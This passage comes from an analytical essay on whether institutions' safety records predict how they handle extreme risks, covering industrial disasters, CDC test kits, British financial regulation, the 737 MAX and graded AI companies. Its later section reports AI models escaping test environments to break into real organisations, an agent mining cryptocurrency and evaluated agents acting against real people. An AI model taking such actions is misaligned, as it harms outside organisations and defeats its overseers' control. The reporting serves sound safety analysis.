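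The regulator shares responsibility. It had close ties to the industry because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an engineer reported false records at TEPCO, but the government took two years to make this public, and officials gave the engineer's name to the company. The authorities also accepted the 5.7-metre estimate and did not require operators to plan for a long loss of all power. A stricter regulator might have forced even a reluctant TEPCO to protect its generators.

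How foreseeable the disaster was remains in dispute. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that it was man-made and that both TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen it. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable for failing to order defences, because a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the larger wave that came. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. However, a criminal conviction requires a high standard of proof, and a sea wall was not the only possible defence. One air-cooled generator at Fukushima Daiichi survived the flood and saved reactors 5 and 6, so moving or waterproofing equipment might have helped even against a wave nobody had predicted exactly.

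### Whether dishonesty and ignored warnings predict better

In all four cases, the people who could act on bad news either did not receive it or did not act on it. Longford's staff did not report the August incident. According to Texas City's business plan, people were hiding incidents "in fear of consequences". FirstEnergy misled its regulator about its inspections, and TEPCO held back its wave estimate. These habits would more plausibly carry over to novel risks than skill at preventing falls would.

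Such failures are also common, though. In 2004 BP's auditors reviewed reports on 35 of its businesses around the world and found weak leadership and accountability in 28 of them. Suppose that every BP site heading for a disaster had this weakness. Since 80 per cent of the businesses had it anyway, it could multiply the estimated risk by at most

$$\frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25$$

A risk of one in 1,000 a year would become one in 800. The Baker Panel found apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale in 2005.

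Recorded warnings can be a sign of good management. We know so much about the fears at Texas City because its managers commissioned a survey and accepted the results. A worse-run refinery might have asked nobody and left no documents for investigators to find. Outsiders learn of dishonesty only when concealment fails, as it did when an informant exposed TEPCO's false records. A company with no known falsifications may therefore be honest or just better at concealment.

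A fairer measure would be the share of its own warnings that an institution acts on. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33 per cent of the actions its process safety investigations had called for. At Longford, an auditor could have noticed by 1997 that Esso had budgeted for the same hazard study three years in a row without doing it. This measure doesn't penalise a company for looking for problems, and an overseer can calculate it before anything goes wrong. But it still depends on honest figures. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found problems with how it scheduled and tracked them, and the panel did not believe the numbers.

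The panel's report also allows a rough test without hindsight, because it recorded leaks at BP's four other American refineries years before a fatal accident at one of them. In 2005 the small refinery at Toledo, Ohio, had 99 leaks, more than five times as many as the next highest of the four. Its maintenance workers were also among the most critical of their process safety training. In 2022 a release of naphtha at Toledo caused a fatal fire, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects the accident with Texas City. A random guess among the four refineries would have had a 25 per cent chance of picking Toledo, and a lot can change at a refinery in 17 years. Still, the leak count was highest at the refinery that later had the fatal fire, and it measured the same kind of hazard.

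## Case histories of government agencies: disease control, financial supervision and aviation

Many government agencies are responsible for both an everyday hazard and an extreme one. A disease-control agency tests for influenza every winter and must also prepare for a new virus, while a financial regulator may police unfair sales and also supervise the soundness of banks. When such an agency fails at the extreme task, investigators can find out how it divided its staff and attention between the two. They are still judging in hindsight, as they are with refineries and reactors.

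### The American test kits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had one of the best reputations of any public health agency before COVID-19. In 2009 it began shipping a test for swine flu, a new strain of influenza, about two weeks after identifying the first American case. In February 2020 it sent state and local laboratories a test for the new coronavirus, and within days some reported they could not get the kits to work.

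*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) explains how this happened. CDC's influenza laboratory produces a flu test every year and has written procedures for making it. But CDC assigns each new disease to the laboratory that studies the most similar diseases. For COVID-19 that was a research laboratory with two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division, and got about 13, some of them part-time.

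The scientists had to invent procedures while they developed the test. A second CDC laboratory made both the test's chemicals and the copies of viral genetic material needed to check them. It normally kept these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the chemicals can make a clean sample look infected. Under pressure to hurry, it did both at once, with extra precautions. Staff used about four versions of the quality-control procedures and shipped kits before finishing the checks. CDC's scientists later concluded that contamination had caused false positives and that a design flaw might have caused others.

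Accounts differ on what staff knew before they shipped the kit. KQED's *CDC Report*, which draws on an internal review, says laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. According to an internal analysis cited by the HHS Office of Inspector General, staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping.

This case supports the view that competence is domain-specific, even within one agency. Particular staff in CDC's influenza laboratory knew how to manufacture a test, and documents there recorded the method, but nobody had a plan for transferring that knowledge to other parts of the agency. Most leaders of the centre in charge were not scientists, so they were in no position to notice the problem. They told the auditors that they had trusted the scientists.

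The best rival explanation is that CDC's routine laboratory record was never as good as its reputation. In 2014 the agency admitted that dozens of staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. The same year, its influenza laboratory contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and sent it to another government laboratory. Senior managers did not hear about the mistake for six weeks. Outside advisers called the leadership's commitment to laboratory safety "inconsistent and insufficient". BuzzFeed News reports that Congress, presidents and CDC leaders had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades. CDC published a quality manual in 2013 but set no deadline for following it, and the coronavirus laboratory had not put a quality system in place.

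On this view, CDC's record did predict the failure, but people were looking at the wrong part of it. The influenza laboratory might not have avoided the contamination either, since it had made a similar mistake. But it would have started with more staff and tested procedures, so the unusual choice of laboratory probably still mattered.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's disease-control agency had the worse reputation of the two. In May 2015 a traveller came home from the Middle East with MERS, which kills about a third of known patients. Officials at first declined to test for it because the traveller had reported visiting a country with no known cases. The government kept the names of the affected hospitals secret for more than two weeks, while patients moved between them. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38.

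South Korea responded by adding isolation beds and building a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. It also changed the law in 2016 so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and authorised their first test kit on 4 February. By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States, with over six times the population, had tested about 60,000.

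This is the best evidence so far that a bad record can force reform. Hallett describes a similar change in Taiwan after the 2003 SARS epidemic. But people tend to mention these two countries because they did well. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, which founded a national public health agency the following year. In 2021, Canada's auditor general concluded that the agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19.

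South Korea also learned from a danger very similar to the one it faced later. MERS and COVID-19 are both coronavirus infections, laboratories detect them with the same method, and both spread in hospitals. As with the banks' two crises, responding to the first event was close to practice for the second, so the Korean case is weak evidence about how institutions handle unfamiliar dangers.

A rival explanation is that South Korea's system could survive a bad kit and the American one could not. South Korea authorised kits from several private companies within weeks. In the United States, CDC's own laboratory was the only one able to test patients until others could get its kit working. Suppose that any kit made in a hurry has a 30 per cent chance of failing. A country with one supplier then has a 30 per cent chance of having no test. With three suppliers whose kits fail independently, the chance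 is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or just under 3 per cent, even if no supplier is any more skilful than CDC. This explanation and the reform explanation overlap, because MERS was the reason South Korea redesigned its system. But South Korea also had companies able to make the kits, which it did not owe to MERS.

### Britain's influenza plan

Britain's experience suggests that the three weeks CDC lost without a working test kit probably explain only part of the American delay. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), says that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity. By March it had stopped widespread testing in the community.

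British officials had a good record with small outbreaks. Britain had one confirmed SARS case and no deaths. It had three Ebola cases during the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, and none spread. An official review called the response to swine flu in 2009 "proportionate and effective". Hallett counts the preparations for small outbreaks as a success, but England's treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, used the term "large scale" for a few hundred cases. It never planned to do mass testing or contact tracing, and before the Covid-19 pandemic it had not prepared to expand laboratory capacity in an emergency.

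Hallett's main criticism is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed they could not stop influenza from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the sick. None of the exercises held across the country tested a pandemic of any other new disease, so officials never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The health department began studying how East Asian countries used quarantine but put the work on hold.

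All of this looks like domain-specific competence, with an element of reversal. Hallett says swine flu lulled governments into "a false sense of security" because the virus was milder than expected. Many stockpiles went unused, and the plans looked adequate without facing a severe test. A later exercise found that officials were relying on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. They seem to have treated a lucky escape as evidence of resilience, much as participants do in experiments on near misses.

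But Britain was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic either, which is the strongest objection to the domain-specific reading. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When a committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again. A board of officials started work on the problems but left out three of the main issues the ministers had raised, including restrictions on people's movements. The board did not meet for a year, from November 2018 to November 2019.

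The better explanation may therefore be that the British government was poor at acting on its own warnings, whatever the hazard. An outsider could have checked this in 2019 by asking whether the government had acted on the 22 detailed lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Money and politics also contributed. Officials complained in 2017 that the health department had too few people for the work, and planning for a possible no-deal Brexit later took staff away from it.

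Britain had never faced a coronavirus pandemic, but The National (2024) reports the inquiry's finding that one "was foreseeable". The World Health Organization listed MERS and SARS as research priorities in 2017, and the next year it added "Disease X" to stand for an unknown future infection. In 2003 a former head of virology at Britain's public laboratory service had recommended more local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. Officials needed to act on advice they already had, which should be easier than recognising a danger that nobody has described.

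### One regulator for mis-selling and bank failures

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance from 2001 to 2013, was responsible for both consumer protection and the soundness of banks. Unfair selling steadily produces complaints, newspaper stories and fines, while supervising bank soundness may produce no visible results until a bank fails.

Northern Rock was the first large failure. A US embassy cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate* describes it as the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, which had funded its growth mainly with short-term loans from other banks instead of customers' deposits. When banks stopped lending to one another in August 2007, the Bank of England had to rescue it. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised Northern Rock the following February. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel had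 put the lender under the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

Northern Rock's record on bad loans looked excellent because it reported less than half as many mortgages in arrears as the industry average. In 2010 the FSA fined the bank's former deputy chief executive for leaving about 1,900 loans out of those figures. But even accurate figures would have helped little, because they measured whether borrowers were repaying the bank, and the danger was that the bank's own lenders would stop lending to it. Its rapid growth and short-term borrowing were easy to see, and these also distinguished the American banks that suffered most in the crisis.

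The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock and published a summary in March 2008. Their main findings were that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets threatened its business, that FSA managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and that too few people were assigned to the bank (*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock*, 2008). *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that the FSA had kept no record of key meetings.

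*FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, a commentary by the finance professor Varma, is unimpressed by the review because anyone can criticise supervisors with hindsight. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome. Both have a point, since a British regulator could not have made banks around the world resume lending, though it could have asked Northern Rock in 2006 to borrow for longer periods.

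Royal Bank of Scotland needed £45.5 billion of public money. The FSA's report on the bank's failure, published in December 2011, counted the major topics that the FSA's board had discussed between January 2006 and July 2007. Of 61 topics, only one concerned banks' financial soundness, and none concerned liquidity. This evidence is less affected by hindsight because the count covers every major topic in the period, not just those that turned out to matter. Meanwhile, a campaign called Treating Customers Fairly had become one of the FSA's main priorities.

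These reviews support a slightly unusual version of the idea that competence is domain-specific. The FSA may have had people who could judge a bank's funding, but it focused on the more visible task, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

But the FSA also protected consumers poorly, which suggests that a general lack of competence contributed to its failures in both areas. British banks sold millions of people loan repayment insurance that many did not need or could never have claimed on. The FSA began regulating these sales in 2005 and found serious problems within a year, but did not make rules requiring firms to review their past sales until 2010. Banks eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. Anyone who had judged the FSA by its handling of this scandal would have been right to worry about its supervision of banks too.

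In both failures, the FSA relied heavily on firms' own managers to behave sensibly. Even after the Northern Rock audit, its board reaffirmed that firms' boards and managers carried the main responsibility, according to the FSA statement carried by Mondo Visione. The FSA's defenders can answer that politicians wanted light regulation. In its report on Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA argued that stricter supervision before the crisis would have met with loud complaints. If so, an equally skilful regulator in the same political climate might have done no better, and the record reflects the government's wishes as much as the agency's ability.

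### Splitting the regulator

In April 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates how firms treat their customers. Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, had proposed this arrangement in 1995 and called it "twin peaks", arguing that the two jobs have different aims and need different skills. The split also resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of separating easily measured work from other work.

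There is little evidence that the split by itself prevents bank failures. Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998 and the Netherlands in 2002. None of Australia's large banks failed in the 2008 crisis, but the Dutch government had to nationalise the Dutch operations of one large bank, Fortis, and put €10 billion into another, ING. Before the FSA took over, the Bank of England supervised British banks without also policing sales to consumers. It still failed to prevent the collapse of Barings in 1995 after one trader hid enormous losses.

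Specialising did not guarantee success with consumers either. London Capital & Finance, which sold risky bonds to the public, collapsed in January 2019 owing £237 million to about 11,600 people. An independent investigation found that the Financial Conduct Authority had not supervised it effectively. The split does prevent a surge in complaints from taking up the time of the staff who monitor banks' funding. As with separate safety teams at a refinery, it also makes the consumer record a poorer guide to how the country would handle a banking crisis.

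### Fewer deaths and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, runs air traffic control and approves aircraft designs. Few regulators have a better record. A joint government and industry safety team reported that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

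During those years the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. One flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed the following March, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both airlines were foreign, so neither crash appears in the American airline statistics. The FAA's domestic record could therefore be excellent even though it had approved a dangerous aircraft.

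In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed its handling. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing allowed MCAS to move part of the tail about four times as far as before, and did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted movement within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The pilots' manual did not explain the system.

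A congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". These are the findings of the committee's Democratic majority, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes. But a panel of aviation regulators from several countries and the transport department's inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it approved the aircraft.

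### A new hazard or a failure of delegated review

Reviewers needed no new science to ask what MCAS would do if its sensor failed, because engineers already knew that automation relying on one faulty sensor can kill people. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people, after a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach. MCAS was still arguably a novel hazard, since earlier 737s did not have it and pilots had to counteract it without knowing it existed.

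Delegated review is the better explanation. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes an arrangement in which Boeing employees carried out checks on the FAA's behalf. Around 1,500 employees worked under it, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. The FAA could hardly have rechecked everything, and it depended on Boeing to tell it when a design change mattered.

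Delegation cannot be the full explanation, because the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, including all the years in which deaths were falling. The good record may even have encouraged more delegation. Congress extended the practice in a law that took effect on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. If an overseer's success persuades politicians that it can check less, its good record helps cause later failures, which would be a form of reversal. It is hard to tell, though, how much the record influenced Congress compared with the industry's lobbying.

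The battery of an earlier aircraft, the Boeing 787, is a cleaner test of how the FAA handles novelty. No airliner had used large lithium-ion batteries in this way before, and the FAA wrote special safety conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice, when the whole fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of such events by then would have been

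$$\lambda = \frac{52{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.0052$$

and the chance of two or more about $\lambda^2/2$, or one in 74,000. American accident investigators found that the safety assessment had not allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft nine days after the first event.

The FAA was slower with the 737 MAX, where it had an estimate of its own. After the Lion Air crash its analysts calculated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed some 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 to 45 years. At the shorter lifetime the rate is

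$$\frac{15}{4{,}800 \times 30} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}600}$$

crashes per aircraft per year. Roughly 300 of the aircraft were in service during the four and a half months before the second crash, which makes about 110 aircraft-years and a chance of about 1 per cent that one would crash. One crash cannot establish the true rate, but the estimate was probably much too low. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the Ethiopian crash, when most other countries had already done so.

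These cases are consistent with competence being domain-specific, if a domain is defined by the method an agency uses rather than the hazard it handles. American aviation became safer largely because investigators studied each accident, airlines shared reports of near misses, and regulators required changes. Rasmussen associated this kind of learning with rare but recurring accidents. Approving a new design requires predicting how it will fail before there are any accidents to study, and a falling death rate is much weaker evidence of that skill.

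The main rival explanation is that the FAA's record always made it look better than it was. The risk of dying on a flight fell throughout the world over the same period, from about one in 2.7 million boardings in 1998–2007 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 by Arnold Barnett's calculations, so better engines and cockpit warning systems may explain much of the improvement. The FAA has also failed at the work it knows best. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near an airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in a little over three years, and the FAA had those data before the collision.

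The 737 MAX crashes led to some reform. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, and the FAA took back some checks from Boeing. Then in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced the bolts that held it. The FAA's head told Congress the agency had been "too hands off" in supervising the company. The missing bolts were an ordinary manufacturing fault, and nobody caught it despite five years of close attention to Boeing.

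## AI companies: records on current harms and preparation for catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't compare AI companies' records with how they handled one, as they did for banks and nursing homes. A weaker test is whether companies that do better on everyday harms also prepare better for extreme ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, grades nine companies on both in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

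Its staff collected public documents, test results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then read this evidence, which was sorted under 37 indicators, and gave the companies letter grades in six domains. The current-harms domain covers models' scores on published safety tests, users' privacy, responses to serious incidents and sales to armed forces. Safety frameworks are documents in which a company states which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

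### The grades as numbers

The table lists the companies by overall rank and gives each grade's value on the American grade-point scale. xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− (2.7) | B− (2.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
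| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) |
| Meta | D− (0.7) | C− (1.7) | F (0) |
| Z.ai | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | D− (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |

Write $h$ for a company's current-harms grade and $e$ for its existential-safety grade, with bars for the averages. The correlation is

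$$r = \frac{\sum (h-\bar h)(e-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2\,\sum (e-\bar e)^2}} = \frac{3.51}{\sqrt{7.36 \times 2.94}} \approx 0.75$$

The same calculation for current harms and safety frameworks gives 0.70. With nine cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so this and the 0.75 both just pass. Taken at face value, these results are some of the strongest support for general competence in any industry. But with so few cases, the true value behind the 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

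Nearly all of the relationship comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.2 points on current harms, and the other six average 0.8. Among those six, the correlation between current harms and safety frameworks falls to about 0.1. Their correlation between current harms and existential safety can't be computed because all six have an F in existential safety. The relationship for countries' preparedness scores weakened similarly when researchers compared rich countries only with each other.

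National law also affects the grades. China requires companies to label AI-generated text and images, which counts towards the current-harms grade, but it has no binding national rules on frontier risks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do fairly well on current harms but have published no safety framework. Meta has a detailed framework but a poor grade for current harms.

### What the grades measure

The same panel supplied both sets of grades. A reviewer who thinks well of a company may grade it higher in every domain, which would create a correlation even if the underlying qualities were unrelated. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how large this effect is. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic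 AI risk, and that several panel members share its worries. Those views could make the grades harsher overall, but they don't explain why some companies did better than others.

Openness is a more serious confounder. Journalists and outside testers supplied some of the evidence, but most of it was public information, and companies largely control what becomes public. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. One of the other domains is information sharing, and grades there correlate with existential safety at 0.97, far more closely than grades for current harms do. It is possible to ask how much of the 0.75 remains once openness is taken into account. Writing $I$ for information sharing, $H$ for current harms and $E$ for existential safety, the partial correlation is

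$$r_{HE\cdot I} = \frac{r_{HE} - r_{HI}\,r_{EI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HI}^2)(1-r_{EI}^2)}} = \frac{0.755 - 0.792 \times 0.971}{\sqrt{(1-0.792^2)(1-0.971^2)}} \approx -0.1$$

Once information-sharing grades are taken into account, companies' current-harms grades have no remaining relationship with their grades for existential safety or safety frameworks. This is a rough check with only nine companies, and it may remove too much, because the information-sharing grade partly rewards leaders for talking about extreme risks. Still, a company's openness alone predicts its existential-safety grade in the Index almost perfectly.

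The existential-safety grades also measure effort rather than results. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. A large, rich company can do both without being any better at avoiding a disaster.

Framework grades have a similar problem. They depend heavily on documents, so a long, precise framework can earn a company a better grade even as the company becomes less bound by it. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B− between December 2025 and July 2026, but one reviewer in the July edition judged that the company had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening its promise to pause development if its systems became too dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises.

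### Earlier editions

The same calculation works for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Edition | Companies | Current harms and existential safety | Current harms and frameworks | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
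| Summer 2026 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

All eight correlations are positive, but they are not independent, because the editions cover mostly the same companies and four reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur) sat on every panel. The grades also change a lot between editions. In summer 2025, OpenAI had the highest grade of any company for current harms (B) and an F for existential safety. Five months later, it had a C− and a D. The company is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so some of the movement must come from new indicators, evidence and reviewers. In the Winter 2025 edition, the correlation between current harms and frameworks was −0.58 among the five lower-ranked companies. Neither that figure nor the 0.1 in the latest edition is meaningful, because five or six companies are too few.

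Another check is to compare each company with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines. Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions. If the same management habits drove both grades, a company that improved on current harms should also have improved its framework, but the correlation between the two changes is only about 0.1. Meta fell from D+ to D− on current harms while its framework rose from D+ to C−. The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain between the editions, which makes the grades less comparable, but there is no sign here that companies improve at both kinds of work together.

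### Lawsuits and images

One of the new indicators covers serious incidents and companies' responses to them. Many of the incidents are court cases, so much of what follows is allegation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot contributed to the death and that the company had deliberately removed safeguards. Another family alleges that ChatGPT falsely reassured their son about a fatal combination of drugs. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version involved.

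Google was a defendant in five lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI, a company founded by former Google employees. All five were settled in 2026. Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. Another lawsuit blames Google's own chatbot, Gemini, for a man's suicide. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis line many times.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The verdict is limited evidence about AI because it concerned Meta's platforms in general and Meta had asked the court to keep chatbots out of the trial.

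The xAI case is the least ambiguous. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, but reporters found that people could still make sexualised images of them in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

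Reviewers saw all this before they assigned the July grades, so those grades can't count as a prediction of it. The December 2025 grades are a fairer test. xAI received the only F for current harms in that edition, a few weeks before the wave of images. A random guess would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking xAI. This is encouraging for the Index, but it uses one everyday harm to forecast another, so it gives little evidence about whether a company's record on everyday harms predicts how it handles catastrophic risks.

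The companies' grades for current harms don't closely match their recorded incidents. Mistral has an F mainly because its models did badly on safety tests, and the Index lists only one incident for it, in which hackers stole its source code. OpenAI has a C and the longest list of alleged deaths, but the list may well be longest because far more people use its chatbot. Lawsuit counts need to be adjusted for the number of users, just as mine injury counts need to be adjusted for hours worked. The lawsuits also come mostly from the United States, where families can sue easily and American companies have most of their critics.

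### Break-ins during safety tests

Incidents in the summer of 2026 provide a test that the reviewers could not have known about, because the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. AI companies set their models exercises in breaking into computers to check whether the models could help hackers. In several of these exercises, models ended up inside real systems belonging to other organisations.

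OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In early August, Meta described a similar mistake and break-in (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had also hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

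These four companies are also the four that the Index ranked highest overall. If the break-ins had been equally likely at any of the nine, the chance of exactly the top four having them would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{1}{126}$$

or under 1 per cent. A naive reader could take this for excellent evidence of reversal.

The better explanation is that a company has to run these tests to have an accident in one, and has to notice the accident to report it. For risk assessment, which covers this kind of testing, the Index gave each of the top three companies a C+ and Meta a D+. The other five got a D− or an F, and reviewers found little or nothing to assess at most of them. The leading companies also have more capable models, which are better at breaking into computer systems. The cases weren't entirely independent either, since Anthropic and Meta had both hired the outside testing firm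 Irregular. Alibaba Cloud, which got an F for risk assessment, also had an incident, during training. An experimental agent opened a connection to an outside computer and used company hardware to mine cryptocurrency, and a firewall detected this before the researchers did.

Suppose that a company runs $N$ tests, that each has a probability $p$ of ending in a break-in, and that the company finds and reports a share $d$ of them. The expected number of reported cases is

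$$E = N \times p \times d$$

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and at first found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had got into outside systems. A hypothetical rival whose models did this three times as often per test, but which ran only 20,000 tests and found half of the break-ins, would report about 1.3 cases on average. Ranking the two companies by reported cases would wrongly make the rival look more careful.

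The share of incidents that a company finds depends on how hard it looks, so a company that had not searched would have a cleaner record today than Anthropic. Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's announcement and found the three incidents within a day, though the earliest dated from April. By the time it published, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's count might have stayed at zero. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its first search missed a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

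### Disclosure and correction

Like the nursing homes' star ratings, the grades may predict how a company handles an incident better than whether it has one. Anthropic, which has the best grade for information sharing (B+), published a detailed account six days after it found the incidents. Meta, which has a D+, issued a short statement and promised a full report after its investigation. These responses fit the grades, but the companies were at different stages of their inquiries, and OpenAI, which has a lower grade than Anthropic, was the first to disclose.

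It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a company has corrected its failures. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values or judgement. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revised that account, also blaming the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, built a monitor that stops a model when it tries to leave its test environment, and written rules for outside testers. Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation, which is a better basis for trust than a company's description of its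 own reforms.

The same document contains an example of competence that failed to carry over. In April 2026 Anthropic started a company-wide drive to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the drive left out safety tests, especially those run by outside firms. The company had people with the right skills, but they were protecting its own systems, so their work did not address the danger that its models would attack someone else's.

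An overseer with a good reputation also had a safety failure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, reported in August that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It said it had contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

### Should consumer harms count against a company?

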